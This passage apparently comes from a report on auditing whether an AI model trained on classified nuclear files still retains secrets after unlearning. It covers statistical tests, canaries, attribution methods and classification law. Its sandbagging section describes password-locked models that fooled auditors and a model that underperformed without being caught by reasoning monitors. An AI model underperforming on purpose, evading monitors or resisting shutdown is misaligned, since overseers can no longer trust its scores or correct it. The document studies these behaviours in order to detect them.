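This subtraction is more reliable the more closely the two groups of questions match. The physics questions should need the same kinds of calculation as the other group and be about as hard. The baseline's scores of 31 and 30 suggest that the difficulty is similar. The answers to the physics questions must also be absent from the classified files, or the sanitized model could have learned them there. If the reviewer had subtracted the gain on published facts instead, 11 points would have remained, and the model would have appeared to retain classified knowledge.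 The baseline already answered nearly all the published-fact questions correctly, so extra skill could raise that score only slightly.

The 7-point gain on arbitrary details is smaller than the gain on derivable secrets, but it is much stronger evidence of leftover classified knowledge. A model cannot use physics to work out that the foundry chose 11 degrees when 9 or 14 would have worked as well. The baseline's two correct answers show roughly how often a guess succeeds. The writers should choose details with many equally plausible alternatives, since a model trained on more text will be better at guessing a common value.

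To find out whether the 7 points could be chance, the reviewer compares the models question by question. Suppose both got 1 arbitrary detail right and both missed 90. That leaves 9 questions on which they differed: the sanitized model alone was right on 8, and the baseline alone on 1. If neither model had an advantage, each of those 9 questions would be equally likely to favor either of them, like a coin toss. The chance of at least 8 favoring the sanitized model is

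(9 + 1) / 2⁹ = 10/512 ≈ 0.02

There are nine ways for 8 of the 9 to favor the sanitized model and one way for all 9 to favor it. This calculation is the exact, one-sided form of McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results. It is one-sided because only an advantage for the sanitized model would suggest leftover secrets. The reviewer has to choose that direction before seeing the scores.

The calculation treats the questions as independent. If all eight answers came from one furnace log, the model may have retained only that document. That is still a failure, but the reviewer learns little from it about the rest of the archive. Drawing each question from a different document reduces this problem.

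The result is also sensitive to grading errors. If three of the eight details turned out to be derivable, the count would be 5 to 1 and the probability would rise to 7/64, or about 0.11. A grader can correct a mistake after the test, but only by checking all 100 questions again with equal care, because someone who wanted the model to pass could probably find an excuse to reclassify three answers.

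### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

Suppose the sanitized model alone gave four of the arbitrary details and the baseline alone gave none. The probability of that by chance is 1/16, or about 0.06. By the usual 5 percent standard, a laboratory could report no significant difference between the models, even though one gave four secrets that the other could not. This test can never reach the 5 percent level when the models differ on four or fewer questions, so a laboratory could guarantee a pass by asking very few questions.

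An ordinary significance test assumes that the models are equal and looks for evidence that they differ. In an equivalence test, the reviewer sets a tolerance, say an advantage of 5 points, assumes that the true advantage is at least that large, and clears the model only if the data make this implausible. A small or careless test therefore makes it harder for the laboratory to get its model cleared.

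The 2 leftover points on derivable secrets would not pass. Suppose that only the sanitized model was right on 15 of the physics questions and only the baseline on 5, and that the counts for derivable secrets were 17 and 5. The 2-point estimate then has a standard error of about 6.3, so its upper 95 percent limit is 2 + 1.645 × 6.3, or about 12 points, well above the tolerance of 5. If the estimate stayed at 2, the reviewer would need about 1,200 questions in each group to bring the limit below 5.

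A full equivalence test also sets a lower limit, which would catch a sanitized model that scores suspiciously far below its baseline. Choosing the tolerance is hard because a percentage counts all secrets equally, when one may matter more than a thousand others.

### What a clean sample leaves open

A laboratory may have tens of thousands of classified facts and time to test only a few hundred. Suppose the reviewer draws 300 arbitrary details at random from an archive of 50,000, and the sanitized model gives none of them. If it could still give a share *p* of the archive, the chance of 300 misses would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.01, so the reviewer can be 95 percent confident that the model retains no more than about 1 percent of the archive, or about 500 details.

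Reducing the limit to 10 facts would take about 13,000 questions. A sensible compromise is to test every item on a short list of the most damaging secrets and sample the rest at random. Results from the short list can't count toward the 1 percent estimate, because its items weren't chosen at random.

The estimate also assumes that a single question will bring out any fact the model retains. If a question brings out a retained fact only half the time, the limit doubles to 1,000 facts. Rewording the question, or asking for the fact as part of a longer task, may bring out facts that a direct question missed.

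### The "forget quality" score

Machine-learning researchers already have a standard way to compare a treated model with one that never saw the data. The *TOFU* (2024) benchmark uses 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers train a model on all 200, try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them, and compare it with a reference model trained only on the others. Because the authors don't exist, every detail about them is arbitrary, so the benchmark doesn't test knowledge that a model could derive from public information.

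The comparison uses a truth ratio for each question, which *RKLD* (2024) writes out in full. In words, it is

*R* = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) ÷ P(reworded correct answer)^(1/length)

P is the probability the model gives to an answer, and the exponent corrects for length, because longer answers tend to be less probable. If a model gives the words of the correct answer a typical probability of 0.6 and those of the wrong answers 0.15, the ratio is 0.25. A model without the relevant knowledge would give both kinds of answer similar probabilities, so the ratio would be close to 1.

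A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two models' sets of ratios. Its statistic, *D*, is the largest difference between the models in the share of ratios below any one threshold. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. A high value counts as success. *TOFU* checked that a model that has forgotten nothing gets a very low value.

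Treating a high p-value as success repeats the mistake of reading "no significant difference" as "no difference", because the p-value also depends on the number of questions. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) approximates this p-value, called forget quality, as 2 × exp(−*n* × *D*²), where *n* is the number of questions and *D* measures how much the models differ. If *D* is 0.15 in every test, forget quality is about 0.8 with the 40 questions about 2 authors, which looks excellent. It falls to about 0.02 with the 200 questions about 10 authors, and to about 0.0002 with the 400 about 20 authors.

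Forget quality can also miss a few retained secrets in a large set, because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test pools each model's ratios and ignores which question each one belongs to. If a sanitized model matched its baseline on 92 of 100 arbitrary details and had kept the other 8, *D* could be at most 0.08 and the p-value would be at least about 0.9, close to a perfect score. By contrast, the paired count of 8 to 1 gave a p-value of 0.02.

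The truth ratio is worth keeping because it can reveal that a model leans toward the right answer even when it never states it. A reviewer could compare the two models' ratios question by question. Very high ratios would also be informative. If a model gives the correct answer a lower probability than a model that never encountered it would, it has been taught to avoid something. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) found that forget quality sometimes reached its maximum and then fell as treatment continued, because of excessive unlearning. Results can also vary between training runs, and *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) argues for testing several.

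### Refusals

A model that refuses to answer scores the same as one that lacks the knowledge, unless the reviewer counts refusals separately. OpenAI's 2025 tests of deep research included long questions about biological threats. Before the company added safeguards, the model scored above 20 percent in every category without using the web. Afterward it refused reliably, and OpenAI recorded 0 percent on all the steps involving physical work, though the model presumably still had the knowledge.

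Versions of both models without refusal training may still refuse some questions. Anthropic used a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards for several of its biology tests, and it still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks. The reviewer can account for the remaining refusals by reporting a range. If the sanitized model gave 9 of the 100 arbitrary details and refused to give 15 others, it may know between 9 and 24 of them.

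### Deliberate or accidental underperformance

A model can also answer wrongly when it could have answered correctly, which researchers call sandbagging. Researchers disagree about whether models do this of their own accord. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which is skeptical of much research on scheming by AI, notes that in well-known studies the researchers had either told the model to give wrong answers or told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the questions right. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had checked 800 transcripts of Mythos 5.1's answers on tests of dangerous abilities and found no sign of sandbagging that would have affected the results.

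A sanitized model could underperform without any motive to do so. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) lists shallow unlearning among the ways developers might cause this by accident. Such training may teach a model to withhold knowledge it still has.

Taylor and colleagues also tested whether reviewers could detect deliberate underperformance. One team trained two models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and prepared three honest models with distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 hours of staff time to read transcripts, vary the prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one underperformer and wrongly flagging all three honest models. Underperformers trained on a weaker model's actual answers were the hardest to detect. This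 is a concern for a nuclear review because sanitizing aims to make a model look like one that knows less.

Newer models may be harder to catch underperforming. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring, it underperformed without being detected by monitors that read its written reasoning. A reviewer therefore can't rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal underperformance.

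Multiple-choice questions offer a partial check that psychologists use on patients who may be faking memory loss. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing will get about 25 right. A score of 12 or lower would occur by chance only about once in a thousand tests, so it suggests that the person recognizes the right answers and avoids them. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small language models told to underperform favored options in certain positions instead of avoiding the right answers. If the correct answers are spread evenly across positions, a model that always picks the third option will score 25, about the same as guessing. The reviewer can detect this habit by shuffling the options and asking again, but that doesn't show what the model knows.

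Retraining worked better. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct answer from the test restored the underperformers' full scores, while training on examples from other tests did not help. But honest models sometimes improved too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. Even with this method, the second team classified only two of the five models correctly.

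Arbitrary details largely avoid that drawback. One worked example might remind an honest model how to approach a calculation, but one example can't teach it 30 unrelated facts about a foundry. Suppose the reviewer trains copies of both models on one arbitrary detail, leaves that question out of the scoring and repeats the test. If the sanitized model rises from 9 correct to 35 and the baseline from 2 to 3, the sanitized model had retained classified details that its first score didn't reveal. If neither score rises, the result is reassuring but not conclusive, because models that underperform for other reasons may be harder to restore than password-locked models, as Taylor and colleagues warn.

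### Unequal effort

Operators of many current models can choose how much computation to spend on each answer, and this choice can affect scores as much as training does. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 55.1 percent at low effort and 65.4 percent at maximum effort on a test of command-line tasks. That 10-point difference is as large as the skill gain in the worked example. More effort doesn't always help, though, and on a different test the same model's score fell from 62.7 percent at high effort to 59.5 percent at the maximum. The safest approach is to run both models at several settings and compare their best scores.

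Reviewers may also put more effort into one model than the other. Someone who suspects the sanitized model may spend a week coaxing answers out of it and ten minutes on the baseline. When Anthropic had its science fellows try to misuse Mythos 5.1 in a biology exercise, they found that they needed their expertise to phrase questions that got useful answers. In a nuclear review, an innocent follow-up such as "Have you considered brine?" could give the secret away. The reviewers can prevent most of this by fixing the wording in advance and not telling the questioners which model they are talking to. Any prompt that works on one model should also be tried on the other.

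The number of attempts has to be equal for the same reason. If each guess has a 2 percent chance of getting an arbitrary detail right, and attempts are independent, a model allowed 50 attempts has a 64 percent chance of getting it right at least once.

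## Tracing a single answer to its source

The paired test can show that the sanitized model retained something from the foundry's files, but not which answers came from them. One or two of the eight arbitrary details that only the sanitized model gave could be lucky guesses, so someone who has to rule on a particular answer needs evidence specific to it.

### Canaries planted before training

The clearest evidence comes from canaries, which are made-up items that a tester plants in the training data. Suppose the foundry adds the false entry "The register mark of bell 900 is K7QX" to its files, drawing the mark's four characters at random from an alphabet of 32. Nobody can derive K7QX from metallurgy or find it in a library, so a model that produces it almost certainly learned it from the files.

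A model may also retain a canary too weakly to produce it when asked. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, proposed a measure called exposure that picks up these fainter traces. The tester puts every possible code into the sentence, has the model assign a probability to each version, and sorts the versions from most to least probable. Then

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the planted item)

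Four characters from an alphabet of 32 give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, candidates. If K7QX ranks fourth, its exposure is 20 − 2 = 18 bits. If the model never trained on the entry, K7QX is as likely to hold any rank as any other code, so its chance of ranking fourth or better is 4 in 1,048,576, or about 1 in 262,000. Membership inference has no comparable known false-alarm rate.

Carlini and colleagues planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in a small collection of financial news. The trained model ranked the planted number first out of a billion possible numbers, even though it gave 0 a higher probability than 2 as the first digit. Someone who simply asked for the number would therefore probably have received a different one. The team also tested Smart Compose, a Google program that completes sentences in emails and was trained on the messages of millions of users. A phrase planted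 10,000 times in the training data reached an exposure of only 10, which means the model was about 1,000 times more likely to produce it than a random phrase. The team's extraction methods could not have recovered it.

These readings depend heavily on how the tester plants the canary. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted four-digit codes in examples for fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model to a task. When the input already contained the code, one of OpenAI's open models learned to copy it and memorized almost nothing. Its median exposure was below 1.2 after 64 appearances, about what an unplanted code would score. When the researchers blacked out the code in the input but kept it in the answer the model was trained to give, the median reached its maximum of 13.3 by the sixteenth appearance.

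Timing mattered as well, and its effect depended on whether the size of the training steps stayed constant or shrank as training went on. For canaries that appeared eight times, the median exposures were:

| When the canary appeared | Constant step size | Shrinking step size |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth of training | 3.7 | 8.8 |
| Middle fifth | 8.7 | 8.2 |
| Last fifth | 13.3 | 1.3 |

In a model that reads screenshots, canary codes that appeared once had a median exposure of 4.1. That median rose to 7.0 when the team added other canaries that appeared 8 or 16 times.

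A laboratory therefore has to plant its canaries before the classified training and spread them through the files the way real secrets are spread. If it trains the model on a few canaries afterward, their exposure will measure only that extra training, not the months before it. The false entries should appear only in the copy of the files used for training, since a foundry worker might otherwise act on one.

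If a canary survives sanitizing, the treatment failed for at least that record. The reviewer learns much less if all the canaries disappear, because the engineers may have targeted exactly those. Whoever plants the canaries should therefore keep some of them secret from the engineers, as with the probe questions. The reviewer should also measure exposure before the treatment, because a canary that the model never learned can't show whether the treatment works.

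Even a hidden canary is a poor stand-in for a real secret. K7QX occurs in one sentence and is unconnected to anything else, while the salt water may turn up in recipes, invoices for salt and drawings of the cooling tank. A model could forget every register mark and still hint at the salt water by including a brine thermometer in the shopping list for a new foundry. Schwarzschild and colleagues think random codes may be reasonable substitutes for social security numbers or addresses, but they consider it a bigger leap to assume that a model memorizes abstract facts about a person in the same way, and a method for cooling bells is at least as unlike a random code as those facts are.

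### Fingerprints in the files

Even if nobody planted canaries, the files may contain mistakes that work the same way, like the false streets mapmakers have drawn to catch rivals who copy their maps. Suppose a clerk swapped two digits, so the foundry's files give the density of its bronze as 8.37 grams per cubic centimeter instead of 8.73. A model working from public metallurgy would arrive at about 8.7. If the sanitized model keeps giving 8.37 in different contexts and wordings, it very probably learned the figure from the foundry. A correct figure would be weaker evidence, because the model could have derived it from public metallurgy.

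Odd rounding and arbitrary conventions work the same way. The foundry might measure rim thickness a third of the way up the bell, while everyone else measures at the lip, or number its alloys backward from 40. An answer that follows such a habit without prompting is suspicious even if its content is in every textbook.

Fingerprints mislead when they aren't unique to the files. The clerk may have copied 8.37 from an old handbook that is now online. Some slips, such as forgetting to convert from Fahrenheit, are so common that different people make them independently. The reviewer should search the public training text for the error and ask the baseline the same question many times. Several fingerprints in one answer are stronger evidence than one, provided they are independent. If the baseline follows each of three conventions in one answer out of five, all three would appear together by chance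 in one answer out of 125. But if the foundry took all three from the same trade school, a model that learned one of them elsewhere would probably have learned the others too.

Exposure can help detect fingerprints that a model ranks highly but doesn't output. Suppose that, among the 1,000 values from 0.01 to 10.00, 8.37 ranks second for the sanitized model and 310th for the baseline. The exposures are about 9.0 and 1.7 bits. Because 8.37 wasn't drawn at random, the formula no longer gives the odds of a coincidence, and only the difference between the two models is useful as evidence.

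Fingerprints may even remain in the model after the facts around them are removed, because engineers who write unlearning questions will probably concentrate on what a rival bell-maker would want to know and overlook the misprints. A cleared archivist who has spent years with the files is the best person to list the fingerprints. The sanitizing engineers should not see this list, for the same reason they should not see the canaries.

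### Searching the training data for matching text

A laboratory that has kept its training data can search them for the words of a suspicious answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models, whose training text is public and, for the largest model, comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The program finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the training data. It keeps the stretches with the least common wording, fetches up to ten documents for each, and lists first those that share the most distinctive words with the whole conversation. The search uses an index sorted in advance, so it takes about four and a half seconds for a typical answer.

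A matching document did not necessarily cause the answer, as Liu and colleagues warn. In one of their examples, an OLMo model solved a competition problem and wrote out the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, which is 210. The same line of working appears in its training data. The model may have recalled that line or done the arithmetic.

The search can also miss the true source. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), OLMoTrace did poorly on longer pieces of code after their variables were renamed. Each new name broke the matching stretch into short fragments that many other documents shared. Rewording a secret report would have much the same effect. Satvaty and colleagues describe research in which counting close copies as well as exact ones could double the measured memorization.

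*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that could find some reworded sources, because it lists the training documents whose internal representations are most similar to that of its input. The paper presents this relationship as similarity, not causation.

For a nuclear review, searching the public training data is more useful than searching the classified files. If a public document contains the answer, the answer is publicly derivable, though it may still be classified. A match in a classified report shows only that the model could have learned the answer there, which the reviewer usually knew already.

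### Estimating which documents caused an answer

To say that a document caused an answer is to say that the model would have answered differently without it. Influence functions, which came into machine learning from statistics, estimate this without retraining the model:

influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *z* is a training document and *f* measures how probable the answer is under the model. ∇*L*(*z*) is the direction of weight change that raises the error on the document, so training on the document moves the weights roughly the opposite way. ∇*f* is the direction that makes the answer more probable. *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the error on the rest of the training data rises as the weights move away from their trained values. The influence is positive if counting the document more heavily in training would make the answer more probable.

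*H* is hard to compute with because it has as many rows and columns as the model has weights. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation that made the calculation possible for models of up to 52 billion weights. In one example, they looked for the training documents that most influenced an AI assistant's reply that it did not consent to being shut down. For a model of 810 million weights, the top documents shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little else to do with it. For the largest model, the top document was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer asks the crew to stay. If stronger models learn from documents in this more abstract way, a search for matching words will miss more of what influenced them.

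The method could miss the source of a technical fact, because estimated influence fell almost to zero when a document mentioned the key phrases in the opposite order from the question and answer. A foundry memo that mentions salt water before bells might therefore seem to have almost no influence on the answer to "How should I cool a bell?" Grosse and colleagues could also search only part of the training data, and they studied models before they were trained to be assistants. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tried the approach on several tasks and found that it performed poorly in most settings. One reason they give is that a change in a model's weights does not necessarily produce a matching change in its behavior.

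More recently, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found why some of these methods fail and partly fixed them. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, they trained models on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught each one. When a single document taught each fact, a popular method called TRAK ranked the right document first about 90 percent of the time. With fifty differently worded documents per fact, it recovered fewer than 10 percent of them. The share recovered by the approximation that Grosse and colleagues used dropped less, from 70 to 45 percent. Adding documents that only resembled the question reduced TRAK's share almost to zero. A weapons archive would present both problems, because it contains repeated test reports and standard forms.

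Yu and colleagues found that the evidence usually lay in a few tokens of a document, and that the standard calculation averaged them with all the others. The calculation also shrank the contribution of tokens the model already predicted confidently, because the usual measure of error multiplies each token's contribution by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. If the model gives "11 degrees" a probability of 99 percent, the token containing the secret counts for a hundredth of what it otherwise would. Removing this factor and scoring each document only by its highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents by between 35 and 72 percentage points, depending on the method. In one case, the right document moved from 1,499th place out of 1,500 to 12th.

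They also checked the correction by retraining on a separate set of facts. Removing the documents that TRAK had originally ranked highest lowered the model's accuracy by 8 percent, while using the corrected ranking lowered it by 40 percent. The tests on invented facts covered only one-token answers, so the gains may be smaller for a paragraph of engineering advice. An ordinary keyword search also did very well on the invented facts because they had distinctive names. If the classified files are full of code names, the reviewer should try a keyword search first.

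The surest check is still to leave out the documents, train again and see whether the answer changes. This takes so much compute that *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) applied it to only four generated samples, removing up to 100 training texts for each. A laboratory could use less compute by starting from the checkpoint saved before the classified training. It would repeat that stage without the suspected reports, sanitize the resulting model in the same way and ask the question again. If the answer disappears in several repeated runs, the reports were probably its source. If it remains, the model may have learned it from other classified reports, from public text or by calculation.

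Even perfect attribution would not show whether knowledge is residual, because it might correctly trace a figure to the foundry's files when that figure, like the one for tin, could also be derived from public sources. Attribution helps the reviewer find the documents to test, but the reviewer still needs the baseline.

### Comparing the models' internal activity

A reviewer can also examine the models' activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes between reading its input and producing an answer. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares activations in models before and after narrow fine-tuning, which is further training on a single subject. The 33 fine-tuned models included some trained on false facts about baking cakes and one trained to express a love of cats.

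The team ran each pair of models on 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the subject. They recorded middle-layer activations for the first five tokens and averaged the difference between the two models. They translated this difference into words. They also added an enlarged version of it to the fine-tuned model's activations as the model wrote. The results clearly reflected the training. The model trained on cake recipes, for instance, began to write about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

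To measure how much this revealed, the team gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had learned. With the activation results and five test prompts, the agent identified the general subject for 91 percent of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39 percent, using 50 prompts. The top two grades required specific details. The agent with activation results earned one of those grades for 30 percent of the models, and the chat-only agent did for 1 percent.

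The method would probably work less well on a nuclear model. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text during fine-tuning, most of the trace disappeared, and the agents' average grades fell to the grade for naming the subject or lower. Broad training like that used to produce a chat assistant left little or no trace. A laboratory would probably train on varied reports and mix in public text to preserve the model's other abilities, so a faint trace or none would not be reassuring.

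A strong trace would be ambiguous too, because unlearning is itself narrow fine-tuning. The difference in activations may reflect the engineers' questions about the secret subject instead of anything left over from the files. To tell which, the reviewer could apply the same unlearning to a spare copy of the baseline on the classified network. That copy would show what kind of trace unlearning leaves, though it could no longer serve as a clean baseline for test scores. If the laboratory started from a public model, outsiders could make a similar comparison after a release and might learn which subjects the laboratory had tried hardest to remove.

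### Replaying the derivation

The reviewer can also have a baseline model try to reach the same answer from public sources. The reviewer gives the baseline the question without hints, along with access to a library that ends on the same date as the sanitized model's public training data. If the baseline succeeds, the reviewer checks each step against the document or calculation behind it. The record of the attempt shows which pieces the baseline found and what it concluded from them. Bethe and Kidder had no such record in 1979 and could only argue about these two steps.

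A successful replay also needs checking, which the reviewer can do by removing a key document from the library and running the question again. If the baseline still gives the answer, it derived it another way or had learned it in training, possibly from a leak. The written derivation may then have had little to do with how the baseline reached the answer. Whether the public pieces are classified once combined is a separate question for the department.

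If the baseline fails, the reviewer can find where it gets stuck by giving it the steps in the sanitized model's answer one at a time. Suppose the baseline can't calculate the rim thickness until it learns that the foundry casts the bell upside down, and then finishes easily. The casting position is probably where the foundry's knowledge came in, and the rest is ordinary engineering. Failure without that help is fairly weak evidence that the answer relied on the foundry's knowledge, since another baseline or a longer attempt might succeed.

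The sanitized model's explanation of how it reached an answer may not show where the answer came from, because the model generates explanations in the same way as any other text. A derivation is also much easier to write when the answer is already known, which is why a student with the answers at the back of the book can produce convincing working for most of them.

Models are unreliable at reporting what influenced their answers, even when the influence is in the prompt. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave eleven leading models questions together with a user's suggested answer, then asked again without the suggestion. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the prompt included it, but at most once in four attempts when the prompt did not. Nine of the models acknowledged influential suggestions in their final answers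 in only 1 to 31 percent of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71 percent of cases, but it also credited the suggestion in 65 percent of cases where the suggestion had made no difference.

Zhou and colleagues got better results by training smaller models on examples that showed whether the suggestion had changed the answer. The trained models scored between 85 and 90 percent on a measure where guessing scores 50. The same approach would be very hard to use for classified files. A researcher can quickly delete a suggestion from a prompt, but would have to retrain the model without a report to find out whether that report changed an answer.

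The reviewer will learn more by changing the problem. Suppose the foundry's files give the rim thickness for a bell 60 millimeters wide, and nobody there has ever made one of 85 millimeters. If the sanitized model gets the thickness right for both, it can do the calculation, but if it gets only the first right, it probably remembered the figure. A model that can do the calculation might have learned the method from the files, so the baseline should try both sizes too.

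### Models trained on another model's answers

A laboratory might keep the nuclear-trained model (the teacher) and release a second model (the student) trained on the teacher's answers, a method called distillation. Cleared staff would read the answers and remove any secrets before the student trained on them. The student would never have trained on a classified document, so a search of its training data would find none.

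Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student model can pick up traits that are invisible in the teacher model's text. They gave a teacher a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls, though a reader checking them for owls would have found nothing to remove. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version of the research published in *Nature* in 2026, reports that models passed on broadly harmful behavior in the same way.

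Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student started from the same base model. Nature Asia reports that the researchers consider the traits they studied simplistic and the mechanism unclear.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect fragile in the open models they tested. It depended on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the top of the conversation. In one setting, a student that had named wolves in 9 percent of its answers did so in 50 percent when those instructions matched the ones used in training, but in only 13 percent when the researchers omitted them. They did not find the effect in Llama 3.1, which is in the model family that Chandler mainly started from.

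None of these experiments transmitted a technical fact such as 1.37 percent nickel through unrelated numbers, and a liking for owls is much simpler to transmit. The more likely danger is that the teacher's answers reveal something that the cleared staff miss. A teacher model trained on the salt water detail may recommend rust-proof tanks in a hundred harmless answers, and a student model could pick up the pattern. Starting the student from a different base model would probably prevent transmission through unrelated data, but it would not stop the student from learning to recommend rust-proof tanks.

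Distillation can also spoil a baseline. Companies often train new models on text that older models wrote, so a physics twin could pick up the foundry's habits without training on any of its files. If both models then recommended rust-proof tanks, the reviewer would take the advice for ordinary metallurgy. The laboratory therefore needs to record which model wrote each piece of machine-generated text in its training data, and what that model had trained on.

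## When public facts combine into a secret

Most methods of tracing an answer look for a document that contains it, but some secrets aren't in any one document. Suppose customs records show that the foundry bought 2.1 tonnes of tin last year, and its annual report shows that it cast 10 tonnes of bells. Anyone can divide the first figure by the second and get 21 percent, the figure the foundry protects. Neither record is secret, and a search for "21 percent" would find neither.

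A model trained on both records may do the division if asked. The reviewer must then determine whether the law treats the combination as secret, and whether a model not trained on the foundry's files would have produced the same combination.

### When the government can classify a combination

For most national security secrets, section 1.7(e) of the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship. That relationship must meet the order's standards for classification, and the separate items must not already reveal it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013), which restates the rule for NASA, defines compilations as "an aggregate of pre-existing unclassified items of information." The Federation of American Scientists reports that the previous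 order had the same rule, and that the Navy told its classifiers to consider compilation when updating their guides because of the volume of data it stores and transmits.

The order is still in force. In August 2026, the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees classification across the government, wrote in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* that the order defines the rules for national security classification. ISOO's list of current notices still includes a 2017 notice clarifying classification by compilation. Since March 2026, the list has also included a notice on using classified information with AI.

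Restricted Data has its own rules. Lauren Harper points out in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that executive orders govern almost the whole classification system, with nuclear weapons information the most notable exception. A reviewer of a nuclear model therefore has to use the Energy Department's regulation, which treats association and compilation separately.

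Under the regulation on eCFR, an association exists when two or more unclassified facts, combined in a specific way, result in a classified statement. A derivative classifier may classify a document because it contains an association. If the document's portions are marked separately, each part of the association gets the association's classification. A report that contained both the foundry's tin purchases and its output would then carry a secrecy marking on each, although anyone could still look them up elsewhere.

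A compilation is a large number of often similar pieces of information whose "selection, arrangement, or completeness" may add enough value to merit classification. If no classification guide covers a compilation, the Director decides whether to classify it, as with other new questions. The portions of such a document are not marked separately, presumably because no single portion is secret by itself.

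These rules suit a document, whose author has already put the facts together. With a model, the user brings the facts together by asking a question. A reviewer who checks answers one at a time could approve an answer about the tin purchases in one conversation and one about the output in another, without ever asking the question that needs both. The probe questions should therefore include some that require combining several public facts.

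In the *Progressive* case, the government argued that the danger lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another", an argument close to the association rule. Zhang and Henderson want government evaluations to cover AI systems that could reconstruct nuclear secrets by using tools to do their own research, since it is unclear when the result of such work becomes classified.

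### Whether harmless pieces can add up

Classification officers disagree about whether a collection of unclassified facts should ever be secret. Arvin Quist, a classification officer at Oak Ridge, thought it usually shouldn't. His *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991) explains the Energy Department's "keystone" principle that nobody may divide classified information into parts that are all unclassified. If someone cuts a classified drawing into puzzle pieces, at least one piece has to stay classified, or anyone could put the drawing back together. So if unclassified pieces reveal a secret, an official probably misjudged one of them and should classify that piece. Classifying the assembled picture achieves little, because an adversary can assemble it too.

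Quist also argued that releasing an unclassified item does no damage, by definition, so releasing any number of them does none either. This is less convincing, because items can do damage together that none of them does alone. In the tin example, all the damage comes from having both figures. Quist avoided such cases by treating association as a separate subject. He also conceded that the argument can fail when officials weigh risks against benefits. They may release each item because its benefit outweighs a small risk, but the risks can add up while the total benefit stays the same.

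His rule doesn't protect a compiler who adds something of substance. A later version of his study, a book chapter also called *Classification of Compilations of Information*, gives technical handbooks as an example, because an expert has picked the "reliable" data from everything available. Both versions quote guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that allows classifying the fact that a collection is complete or represents an official evaluation. A model trained on a weapons laboratory's files might add these same things to public information.

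It is hard to write a rule for how complete a collection of unclassified facts must be before it becomes classified. The chapter describes a hypothetical case from a classifiers' journal in which the location of one missile silo was unclassified but the locations of all 500 together were classified. Nobody could say whether the locations of 23 silos, or of 499, were classified. Once a model is released, its users decide how many such facts to gather from it.

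The chapter also describes a 1982 case in which a reporter asked for the readiness ratings of all 168 major Army combat units. Under an Army regulation, a single unit's ratings were unclassified. The trial judge ordered the Army to release all the ratings, remarking that different people could have requested them one by one. The Army replied that it would soon have noticed such requests, and the appeals court ruled in its favor. With a downloaded model, nobody would notice a person asking 168 separate questions.

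Even the order of a list can be informative. In 1978 a judge allowed the National Security Council to withhold the unclassified titles of its policy memoranda, but left open a later request for them in scrambled order. In sequence, the titles would have shown foreign analysts what had worried the White House and when. A model's reviewer should therefore check the order in which it puts public facts as well as the facts themselves.

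### The mosaic theory and its critics

The government usually invokes the mosaic theory to justify withholding information that is harmless on its own. In a definition quoted in Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*, David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, wrote that items of little or no use separately "can take on added significance when combined with other items". Just Security reports that since September 11, 2001, the government has used the theory more often to resist Freedom of Information Act requests for government records. Jaffer (2010) observes in *The Mosaic Theory* that nobody disputes the theory as a fact about the world, but that people usually invoke it to argue for doing something.

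In *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), Pozen called the mosaic theory "essentially valid" but argued that agencies had applied it in ways that were "unfalsifiable" and open to abuse. He wanted judges to examine agencies' mosaic claims more closely than precedent required.

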